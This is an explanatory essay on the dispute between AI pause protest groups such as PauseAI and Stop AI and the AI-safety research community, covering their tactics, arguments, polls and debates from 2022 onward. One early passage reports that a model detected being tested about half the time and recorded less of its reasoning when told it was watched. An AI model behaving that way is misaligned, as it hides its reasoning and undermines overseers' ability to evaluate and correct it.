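# The dispute between AI-safety protest groups and the AI-safety research community

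## The protest groups, the research community and what they accuse each other of

Since 2023 several organisations have campaigned publicly for a pause in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a halt to work on systems more capable than today's. Most of them want the pause to be international and verifiable. Their concern is frontier AI, which means the most capable current general-purpose systems and those that companies are training to surpass them. The best known of these protest groups is PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023.

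When the protest groups formed, technical researchers, policy analysts and forecasters had already been working on severe risks from AI for years, some of them inside the AI companies. This research community draws many of its people and much of its money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and holds much of its debate on LessWrong, an online forum. Campaigners accuse the researchers of endless analysis while the danger grows, and researchers accuse the campaigners of reducing a hard question to slogans. Most people on both sides believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and they disagree mainly about what to do.

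### The fear that both camps share

The fear starts from what researchers call the alignment problem. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and mistakes become harder to correct as the system grows more capable than the people supervising it. In the worst case, humans would lose control of such a system, and it could cause their extinction. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that current models do not pose this threat and that almost all existing AI would stay legal under the group's proposal. The proposal would ban more powerful general systems until developers can prove them safe and democratic institutions control them.

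The research community gives much the same account. Rodriguez (2026) wrote *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. She points out that AI now helps build its own successors and that the usual checks are weakening. When safety testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, about half the time it detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading.

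Neither camp can say precisely how large the risk is. PauseAI cites AI-safety researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome, which range from 2 to 97 per cent and average 30. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14 per cent and the median 5. PauseAI reasonably warns that both sets of estimates may be skewed, because people who choose safety work were probably already worried and people who choose to build AI were probably already hopeful.

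### How each camp works

The research community typically produces papers, long forum posts and forecasts. Its members like to state beliefs as probabilities, so that others can challenge the number or check it against events. They advise officials and companies mostly in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this as an "inside game", in which people take jobs at AI companies, in ministries or at think tanks to change companies and governments from within. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer, a newsletter on AI, and AI-safety work.) One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that recruited technical staff from leading AI companies to test new models. Other countries have since set up similar institutes. Such gains can be fragile, as when the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order of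 October 2023, which required some transparency from AI developers.

An outside game puts pressure on companies and governments through public opinion and protest. In June 2025, PauseAI protested at the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. An open letter signed by more than 60 UK politicians followed in August. Miller (2026) recounts in *One year of PauseAI UK* that Google had not given the AI Security Institute access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but gave it early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the pressure having worked but doesn't prove it, since Google may have had other reasons.

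The protest groups lobby politicians as well as marching. PauseAI UK sent a memo to every member of parliament before a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and it drafted some of the speeches. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, also spends much of its effort on legislators and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. Few people are involved. Miller put the British chapter's core at about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, with perhaps 100 more who turn up fairly reliably. Its marches have since drawn bigger crowds, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of marchers in November 2026.

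A few campaigners deliberately break the law. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI, the main group of this kind, with the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In October 2024 Stop AI announced a sit-in to barricade the entrance of OpenAI's office. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), written by an organiser, stressed that the sit-in would be peaceful. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office. According to PauseAI, as reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI's founders started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action. PauseAI's code of conduct requires its protesters to be nonviolent and obey the law.

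Pull the Plug and Stop the AI Race are newer groups. A former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion started Pull the Plug, which focuses on harms AI already causes. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes its first large march. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi leads Stop the AI Race, which marches between company offices in San Francisco. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) covered its March 2026 protest, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* covered a larger one that summer. The table also includes ControlAI, which campaigns on the same risks without demonstrating.

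| Group | Founded | Demand | Tactics | Attitude to breaking the law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Global halt to frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Marches, open letters, lobbying by volunteers | Requires protesters to obey the law | PauseAI |
| PauseAI US | After the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause | International treaty to pause frontier AI | Protests, calls and visits to legislators | Commits itself to following the law | Transformer |
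| ControlAI | 2023 | Recognition by legislators of the extinction risk | Briefings, advertising | Holds no demonstrations | Transformer |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent ban on AI smarter than humans | Sit-ins, blockades, disruption of events | Favours nonviolent civil disobedience | Transformer |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025 | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI develops | Marches, public discussions | No known policy | Transformer |
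| Stop the AI Race | Active by March 2026 | Public commitment by company leaders to a conditional pause; later, an international halt | Marches to company offices | No known policy | Republic World |

Each of these tactics rests on a theory of change, an account of how an activity is supposed to bring about its goal. In the short version in PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the group recruits members, protests make the public aware, volunteers lobby their representatives, and politicians who now feel responsible open negotiations for a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes, who both work for PauseAI, use an invented case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* to show why they think the middle steps matter. A policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament, who finds the argument convincing but does nothing, because none of her voters has ever raised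 the subject and a powerful industry would resent her for acting. If voters had been writing to her for six months, she could risk acting on the same briefing. Da Rui and Fournes also report a similar real case, in which Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. One politician's remark is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does illustrate the public support they think is missing.

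The protest groups and the research community overlap. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is an AI-safety researcher and a doctoral student at Oxford. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, spent six years organising effective altruism groups at Harvard and later did research on the welfare of wild animals, according to *AMA PauseAI US needs money*. A fellow of MATS, a programme that trains AI-safety researchers, joined the summer march that Hindustan Times covered. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz used the "Get Involved" item in his newsletter *AI #195*, which many in the research community read, to suggest both becoming a congressional staffer and joining that day's protest at the AI company Anthropic.

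### The two charges

The strongest case against the researchers starts from their own beliefs. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, perhaps within a few years, cannot treat it as an ordinary research problem, because the companies will not wait for the results. Even an excellent paper or forecast may change nothing unless somebody with power has a reason to act on it. Waiting for a complete plan therefore carries risks that those who wait seldom consider. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted in Transformer, compared the situation to climate change, arguing that nobody had a foolproof plan in 1970 but activism was still the right move. Campaigners add that safety work inside a company can serve as "safetywashing", a show of care that lets development continue at full speed. In *Alistair's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alistair asked why the community was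 not taking direct action, including civil disobedience.

A critic can accept the risk from AI and still oppose the campaigners. The demand to "Pause AI" leaves open nearly everything that would make a pause good or bad: which systems must stop, for how long, who inspects them, who decides that work may resume, and what happens if a major power refuses. A badly designed pause could do harm. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post describes a scenario in which the companies set up a sham body to regulate themselves, obtain a treaty exemption for their own "safety research", and carry on while everyone else has to stop. Protesters who had marched only for a "pause" might not notice that this was not the pause they wanted. The researcher Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, expects a mass movement to "muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals". A critic in the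 forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* wishes that campaigners showed more doubt about both the probability of disaster and the pause as a policy.

PauseAI's FAQ offers a small test of this second charge. It asks the reader to imagine boarding an aeroplane whose engineers put the chance of a crash at 14 per cent, which is the mean of the researchers' answers. The median was 5 per cent, so at least half of them gave 5 or less, and a minority of high answers pulled the mean up. The group prints both figures but bases its comparison on the larger one, so the critics have a point. But few people would board at 5 per cent either, so the simplification doesn't change the practical conclusion.

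Each side accepts some of what the other says. Da Rui and Fournes accept that their demand is simple and defend it as a division of labour, in which a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and policy organisations work out the details. Miller likewise defers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, for the text of a treaty. A volunteer for PauseAI Australia told a technical researcher that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without research to cite.

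### Facts, strategy, manners and trust

Each charge combines four disagreements that call for different answers. Some of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon AI will reach a dangerous level (forecasts of this are called timelines), and whether inspectors could verify a halt. These are factual questions, so evidence can change opinions. Another critic in the same thread on PauseAI objects that AI safety has no scientific consensus like the one on climate change, and compares today's protests to an Extinction Rebellion blockade in the mid-nineteenth century. Someone who believes this will find protest premature however well the protesters behave.

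People who agree on all those facts can still disagree about strategy. A commenter under *most people aren't gonna think PauseAI is anti-tech in general* believes that ordinary people are instinctively wary of a crowd with a strange cause, and that an AI company could easily turn this wariness into dislike. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that many experts underestimate the public's ability to follow complex topics, though she finds the fear of political polarisation more reasonable. Strategists also disagree about the radical flank effect, the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's more extreme wing has on its moderates.

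An exchange under Miller's post shows what an argument about strategy looks like when both parties use the research community's methods. Miller had sketched a future in which protests keep doubling in size, a serious AI accident alarms the country, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a pause. A commenter put rough probabilities on three steps, 0.5 for the doubling, 0.1 for the accident and 0.1 for the government's response, and multiplied them:

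0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Miller objected that the last two steps are not independent, because a government is far more likely to respond if an accident has just happened, and he put the probability of an accident at 0.3. If the government then had an even chance of responding, the product would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, fifteen times as high. All these inputs are guesses, and the even chance is only an illustration, but the calculation shows where the two men differ.

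People in the research community also object to how some protesters behave. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Elmore's public attacks on named individuals have angered many in the research community. One of her targets wrote under da Rui and Fournes's post that he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while she was associated with it, though he still told other people that donating made sense if it matched their values. His objection is to her conduct, so new forecasts or policy papers would not resolve it.

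The last disagreement is about whom to trust. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although all the companies are in the same race. ControlAI, which itself plays an inside game, has published a long criticism of Coefficient Giving. Researchers doubt that the campaigners could keep control of a mass movement once politicians with more skill took an interest in it. Some support for this doubt comes from a founding director of PauseAI Australia, who estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI, and says the chapter has to work to keep its message to politicians on extinction.

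## 2022 to 2023: the first campaigns for a pause, and the objection that they oversimplify

### Why the field kept away from the public

Before 2023 the research community rarely addressed the general public. Its members assumed that ordinary people would not follow the argument and that politicians would think anyone who made it was crazy. That left solving the technical problem and influencing the people building AI, many of whom were friends. Elmore described this approach in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with Michaël Trazzi, who now leads Stop the AI Race. She compared it to climate activists going to parties with oil executives and dating them.

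In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace (2022) criticized a double standard. Grace, who surveys machine-learning researchers for AI Impacts, had noticed that people who hoped to design a perfectly good superhuman AI thought it unrealistic to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She did not claim to know that slowing AI down was right, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved serious work before anyone dropped it.

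Grace's friends and colleagues had given her many reasons to drop the idea of a slowdown. They argued that it might hold back careful American companies and let reckless or foreign ones win, that coordinating the whole world looked hopeless, and that campaigning would betray AI researchers whose goodwill the safety community needed. Grace replied that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, including human cloning and nuclear power. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. That example also shows that caution can do harm. She rejected the charge of betrayal because many AI researchers were worried themselves, and none of them had a right to endanger everyone else.

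She answered the fear of losing a race with a small game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten. If destruction has an even chance, one player can expect the following:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
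| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Building alone, for instance, gives −1 + (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 10) = −1. Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who can talk have a reason to agree to hold back. In an ordinary arms race, with no risk of destruction, each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

Grace stressed that the numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. With her payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent. The average estimate among the safety researchers PauseAI cites was only 30 per cent. But her game also treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building when the rival does not stops being the better choice once the risk passes about 8 per cent. The race objection was therefore much weaker than her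 colleagues supposed, though the game does not prove that slowing down is wise.

### The open letter and the first protests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Counts of the signatures range from over 30,000 to over 50,000. Many people who worked on AI policy objected strongly. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the quarrel exposed an emerging conflict of identity between people concerned about AI's existing social effects and those concerned about more powerful future systems.

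The signatories agreed less than their signatures suggested. For *Why They're Worried*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

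The signatories in the study signed to draw attention to the issue. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could quit on its own. Others hoped to hurry regulators or alert the public. Their own worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and companies releasing products that nobody understood, which the roboticist Alan Winfield called "just bad engineering". About three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part, and those who did may differ from the rest, so we can infer little about the other signatories from the proportions. The study does show that people who disagree about a short demand can still sign it. Campaigners can take this as proof that the method works, but sceptics can reply that a politician who counts the names will misjudge what the signatories want.

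PauseAI followed in May 2023 and held its first protest that month in Brussels. In the United States, Elmore concluded from polls taken after the letter that the public was ready. She expected others in the field to start campaigning and, when few did, began to organise protests herself. On 29 September about 25 people stood outside Meta's building in San Francisco to oppose the company's release of its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. On 21 October she held another protest in a San Francisco park, one of seven around the world before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Her protest drew less press coverage than she had hoped. She told The Inside View that reporters probably found it easier to understand a complaint against a company when the protesters stood outside its offices.

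### Elmore's case for campaigning

Elmore set out her reasoning during the Effective Altruism Forum's week of debate on a pause in September 2023. She began with American campaigns that had helped to end slavery, win women the vote, stigmatise drunk driving and prohibit alcohol. Nobody can prove how much the campaigning contributed in each case, but she argued that even a modest chance of success was worth pursuing when the stakes were so high and so few people were trying. Her list contains only campaigns that got what they asked for, which makes campaigning look more reliable than it is. Prohibition also helps her critics, because the temperance movement won a simple demand and the country abandoned the policy after 13 years.

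She then argued that circumstances had changed. ChatGPT had made powerful AI easy to imagine, so people who once dismissed the danger as science fiction would now listen. Public support would give legislators some protection against industry lobbying. It would also help safety groups that worked with the companies. The Alignment Research Center, which tested models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that companies would refuse it access, and outside pressure might make those companies eager for its approval. She borrowed this division of roles from the animal welfare movement, in which the Humane League attacked the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while the Good Food Institute welcomed Tyson's investment in meat grown from cells.

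She then explained why the demand should be a pause. "Align AI" needs a technical explanation, and a listener who gets it slightly wrong may support something harmful. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. "Pause AI" has a clear direction, and in her view most of the policies that people might take it to mean would be good. It also puts the burden on companies to show that a system is safe before they build it. Campaigners supply what she called the spirit of the law, and legislators and experts write the letter of it. She thought governments could enforce a pause because few companies could train frontier models and almost all of them bought their chips from Nvidia.

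Elmore conceded two dangers. The first was that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might turn against it overnight. She saw no sure way to prevent this, but thought AI would become a party issue whatever she did. She hoped that a broad coalition would be harder to pigeonhole. A commenter thought she had passed over this danger too quickly. He wrote that politicians from both American parties were making sensible statements about AI, and he doubted that Microsoft's executives would have signed that spring's public statement on extinction risk if protests had begun six months earlier. The second danger was unused computing power, which became the main technical objection to a pause.

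### The case against a pause

Nobody in the debate defended the letter's proposal for a six-month pause. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summed up the week, called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to support one of the positions behind it. Most participants thought that the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, and that the pause would therefore change nothing.

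A longer pause runs into what researchers call a computing overhang. AI improves partly because developers can use more computing power and partly because better algorithms get more out of it. A ban on large training runs would stop neither chip factories nor mathematicians. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the available computing power doubles every year and that better algorithms double its value. Effective computing power then grows fourfold each year. Without a pause, developers would use it in steps and could study each new system before building the next. After a three-year halt, the first new system could draw on

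4 × 4 × 4 = 64

times as much as the last one. The world would then meet in one jump whatever dangers it would otherwise have met in three steps. After six months the same growth gives only a factor of two, so the argument has little force against the letter and a good deal against the indefinite pause that Elmore wanted.

Elmore accepted that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She mentioned the researcher Jaime Sevilla's remedy, a limit on training that rises on a fixed schedule so that the surplus never grows large. Governments could also restrict chip production. The size of the jump is uncertain because companies that may not train bigger models would probably buy fewer chips. Still, each remedy adds a condition that the two-word slogan leaves out, and without one of them a long pause could make the situation worse.

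The debate post *AI pause will likely backfire* also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and the post treats those years as an earlier "pause" that produced philosophical arguments, toy experiments and little progress. Elmore answered, in her interview with Trazzi, that the field had been tiny before 2017. She thought theoretical work or safer designs might still succeed with funding on the scale of a great physics laboratory. Neither side could cite a test, since there has never been a well-funded period of safety research without new models.

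Even a pause that every country obeyed might do harm. The same post warns that a government strong enough to enforce a global ban could become a permanent tyranny, and cites Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Barnett discussed pauses with no fixed end and showed that very long delays had serious defenders, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, who had suggested that humanity should perhaps wait a million years. PauseAI's proposed halt has no end date either. It would last until developers can prove their systems safe, so it would be permanent if nobody ever found a proof.

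Other participants favoured a pause but wanted to delay it until researchers had learned as much as possible from stronger models. Alexander called this a surgical pause. Elmore thought it made no sense as a policy, and compared it to braking just before a cliff whose position nobody knows. Anyone able to locate the edge, she said, would already have solved much of the problem. She also argued that legislation takes years, so a campaign that waits for the right moment will start too late. Some people in the field told her to wait for a "warning shot", a serious accident that would rouse the public. She replied that movements which seem to spring up after a disaster usually have organisers already in place, and that the first serious accident might leave no chance to respond.

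Some people agreed with Elmore about the danger but would not campaign. *We're Not Ready*, another post from that autumn, said the world was far from prepared even for early versions of models that could cause a catastrophe, but doubted that advocating a pause at that point was wise. The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe criticised a related habit. They had met too many people who wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop but thought this impossible, and who publicly asked only for what seemed feasible in order to be taken seriously. This hurts a movement that depends on visible support, because each person who keeps quiet makes the demand look more extreme to the next.

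### What fits on a sign

In October 2023, the LessWrong member jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had joined the protest at Meta with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he could think of little else that he fully believed and that would fit on a sign. He wondered how anyone became confident enough for activism. He felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse.

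Elmore answered that a sign works like ordinary speech, in which nobody qualifies every sentence. A speaker with a few seconds has to choose how much detail to give, and a broad statement can be true and clear without being specific. She also thought listeners take away something more general than the policy, roughly that AI is dangerous and that people can decide not to build it. A person can therefore fully support the general aim while remaining unsure about the policy for achieving it. A reader of the dialogue made a similar point with Wittgenstein's idea of language games, saying that words serve different purposes in different settings and that people know not to read a placard as a policy paper.

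Suppose a supporter of a pause writes down exactly what she believes:

> Governments should probably stop companies from training AI systems much more capable than today's, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems. The halt should bind all the leading countries. Otherwise it may only put the least careful ones ahead. It should limit the supply of chips as well as training, leave narrow systems such as medical software alone, and end when independent inspectors agree that the next systems are safe. I think there is a one-in-five chance that a halt would make things worse.

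Cut to two words, this becomes "Pause AI".

| What the slogan leaves out | Does a legislator need it? |
|---|---|
| The reason for the halt | Yes, before anything else |
| Which systems must stop | Yes. A bill that covered all "AI" would stop the medical software too |
| Which countries take part | Yes. It decides whether she votes for a national ban or asks her government to negotiate a treaty |
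| Limits on chips | Yes, once she or her staff start drafting |
| When the halt ends | Yes. Otherwise nobody can say when training becomes legal again |
| The one-in-five chance of harm | Partly. The figure has no place in a law, but the doubt is a good reason for a date on which to review it |

A legislator could not write a law from the simplified message alone. She would learn from it only which direction the marchers favor and that they care enough to march. That may be the information she lacks, as with the member of the European Parliament in da Rui and Fournes's example. Leaving out the details does harm if no expert supplies them later, or if the marchers cannot tell a good bill from a bad one.

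In the dialogue, Miles feared that people would take "Pause AI" to mean stopping the development and use of all AI, including harmless systems that save lives. Elmore replied that she thought she did mean pausing both development and deployment. Yet in the forum debate a few weeks earlier, she had defined a pause as a halt to the development of frontier models, and PauseAI would keep almost all existing AI legal. Miles was right to worry about how a crowd would interpret the slogan, since a leading advocate had given it two different scopes within weeks. A longer message would have carried risks too. Elmore had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was simple, but some people found the protest too technical, and one critic on Twitter implied that it was racist towards foreign companies.

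Miles also objected to arguing for a pause on several grounds at once. Elmore was happy to say that a pause might help with unemployment, misinformation and extinction. Miles believed that an opponent who hears three arguments will answer the weakest and appear to have won. He said that people have worried about nearly every new technology, and that most of those technologies turned out well. In his view, the case against an AI that pursues its own goals becomes less persuasive when it is presented with complaints that would also have applied to the internet.

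He worried more about how campaigning affects the campaigner. He compared careful reasoning to work in a clean room, where technicians wear masks and filter the air, and politics to mud wrestling. He thought someone who picks a phrase because it persuades may forget why she picked it and come to believe it. Elmore thought people could switch between the two ways of talking, and that many in the field were needlessly afraid that campaigning would damage their reasoning. She had found protest hard and lonely rather than easy and enjoyable.

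By the end Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but he still doubted that advocating one would improve the world. Elmore knew a fellow organiser who was unsure about the policy but more confident that campaigning for it was good. Miles came to suspect that people who prize rationality were being irrational in refusing to consider advocacy. He said he still didn't want to campaign himself, but he did want somebody to do it.

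### Ngo's worry about the culture of advocacy

Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, raised a similar concern about the whole community. During the forum debate he sketched two futures, which he admitted were caricatures. In one, AI safety becomes the field that the best young machine-learning researchers join to understand the newest models, and governments that want to regulate can hire from a large pool of competent people. In the other, AI safety resembles environmentalism, with a wider reach and less patience for detail. Activists insult researchers and treat despair as a sign of seriousness. They obstruct useful alignment research, much as some environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power, and the laws they win have many loopholes. Ngo already saw signs of this. Someone had called a friend of his "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt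 it made them complicit.

One reply reversed the comparison. It argued that the technical community might make steady progress and still be too slow, or might draw talented people into work that speeds AI up. A movement like environmentalism, meanwhile, might build coalitions, pass national laws and move hundreds of billions of dollars into solutions, as environmentalists have done for clean energy. Ngo answered that renewable energy is easier to advance with money than alignment, where progress is harder to measure and funding is less scarce. Another commenter disputed Ngo's explanation for the new interest in a pause. He wrote that people now expected advanced AI sooner and so thought a solution less likely to arrive in time, not that they had decided alignment was hopeless. Others argued that declining to give money to a company one considers dangerous is hardly fanatical.

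Ngo supported his argument with anecdotes and an analogy, and his critics relied on other analogies. His position was also milder than it first appeared, since he wanted AI development to slow down, thought public advocacy could be valuable, and asked campaigners to consider their effect on how the community thinks. An exchange in the comments on Elmore's own post gave him some support. She promised to try friendly tactics first and ruled out violence absolutely, but would not rule out hostility, which she thought sometimes works when nothing else does. The exchange left the commenter who had worried about politicisation more worried than before.

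### What experiments and polls found

Critics who work on AI's present harms make a different charge of oversimplification. They say a dramatic story about extinction crowds out attention to bias, misinformation and other existing problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as an existential threat, a source of present harm or a benefit, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

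Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June 2024. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June with 4,800 people. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

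This is good evidence against the idea that one frightening headline makes a reader forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of campaigning, and no evidence about the effect on money or officials' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that governments and funders might still be distracted even if individual readers are not. The participants also did not see a demand for a pause. To test Miles's complaint, researchers would have to show some people "Pause AI" and others a detailed proposal, then ask each group what they thought would become illegal.

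In the week after the letter, the survey firm YouGov asked Americans whether they supported a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, repeated the poll. YouGov also polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, on a statement that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed in May 2023. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that result with a survey of Harvard students that used the same wording.

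| Date | People asked | Question | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | US adults (YouGov) | A pause on AI research, in several wordings | 58 to 61% |
| 2023 | US adults (Rethink Priorities) | The same poll, repeated | 51% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters (YouGov) | Extinction risk from AI as a global priority | 70% |
| August 2023 | US adults | A six-month pause | 58% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | Extinction risk from AI as a global priority | About 40% |

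Elmore was right that a pause was popular in 2023, but the level of support is less certain because a repeat of the same poll found it at least seven points lower. The students' answers also show that agreement can vary widely between groups, although the students and voters were surveyed a year apart and news in between may explain some of the difference. A commenter on Elmore's post noted that Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, so their answers may not reflect opinion in the other countries a global pause would need.

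The polls also asked about a six-month pause, which was milder than the campaigners' demand. Elmore wanted a worldwide halt with no end date. The 58 per cent figure also doesn't show why people said yes. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about lost jobs, bias and misinformation than about extinction, as did many of the experts who signed the letter. If the public's reasons are similar, many supporters of a pause might be content with a law that dealt with those harms and let the training of more powerful systems continue.

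## 2024 to mid-2025: why many who wanted slower AI development stayed out of the protest groups

In March 2025 a computer science student asked on LessWrong why so few people in AI safety endorsed PauseAI. Many of them seemed to want slower development, including the Future of Life Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the dangers of AI, but neither told the public to support the group. The student argued that everyone who favoured a slowdown should back PauseAI openly or that, if a pause was more popular than the organisation, somebody should address that gap. The student also argued that anyone with a different plan should at least be able to show that it was better than a pause.

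Users of the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar discussion in November 2024, titled *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* One defender, yanni kyriacos, complained that critics confused the policy of a pause with the movement for one and with the organisation PauseAI. Another participant replied that a donor has to believe both that a pause is desirable and that PauseAI is likely to help bring it about. People who stayed out of the protest groups doubted each of these points.

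### Whether an indefinite pause would help

Some critics opposed the pause itself. Marcus Abramovitch argued that almost any regulation slows AI down, so legislators should prefer rules that bring a further benefit. A register of chips or compulsory tests for dangerous abilities would slow companies down and also give governments information. Greg Colbourn, who supported a pause, replied that registers and tests achieve nothing unless a company has to stop when a test goes badly. He was right, but his reply is a better argument for a pause that starts under stated conditions than for the immediate one he wanted.

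Matthew Barnett, who had written about indefinite pauses during the 2023 debate, expected AI to speed up medicine and economic growth, so he thought delaying it would cause people to suffer and die. He would reject a five-year delay that reduced existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the reduction were about 10 points. Two defenders of a pause replied that they expected a reduction of roughly that size or more.

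A rough calculation shows where the balance might lie between Barnett's two figures. Suppose that AI would cure cancer, which kills about ten million people a year, and that a pause postponed the cure by five years. The delay would cost 50 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by

50 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00625, or about 0.6 percentage points.

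This leaves out everyone not yet born. Matrice Jacobine, otherwise a critic of PauseAI, pointed out that people who count future generations should accept a delay for a far smaller cut in risk. Barnett thought it unreasonable to postpone something as valuable as a cure for cancer for such a small and speculative gain.

Others thought PauseAI had defined its demand badly. One critic asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Another noted that companies had begun to get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training would not restrict. A commenter on LessWrong feared that a treaty to pause AI might stop companies while armies kept developing it in secret, and guessed that the most advanced AI would be military within about three years. Elmore relied on the single chip supplier to enforce a pause, but that would help against secret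 military projects only if governments also let inspectors into military data centres.

Others thought a pause might be right one day but not yet. In *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, a LessWrong member who worked on AI accepted that a superintelligent system could threaten humanity, but thought language models would never be able to act on their own. The member proposed a test in which a model had to find, install and learn Blender, a 3D graphics program, by itself and then use it to make a sphere. The member predicted that no larger version of GPT would pass. AI agents now do much longer jobs than this, so the prediction no longer supports waiting. Elmore had already warned that legislation is slow, and someone replying to the post pointed out that monitored data centres also take a long time to set up.

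### Whether protest works

One person who planned to donate to PauseAI first listed the reasons not to. Some studies of real protests and some laboratory experiments suggest that protest helps, but such research often fails to replicate. Violent protest seems to reduce public support, so some kinds of peaceful protest might too. Most people already told pollsters that they favoured a pause, so the case for paying to persuade them was less clear. The donor later read every good study they could find, became more confident that peaceful protest works, and added a note correcting the earlier worries about the evidence.

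Another participant, Tao, warned that in politics a bad fight can be worse than no fight. Colbourn replied that nobody else was pushing for a global halt and that it was better to fight and lose than to roll over and die. Tao pointed out that this missed the objection, which was that PauseAI's way of fighting might make losing more likely.

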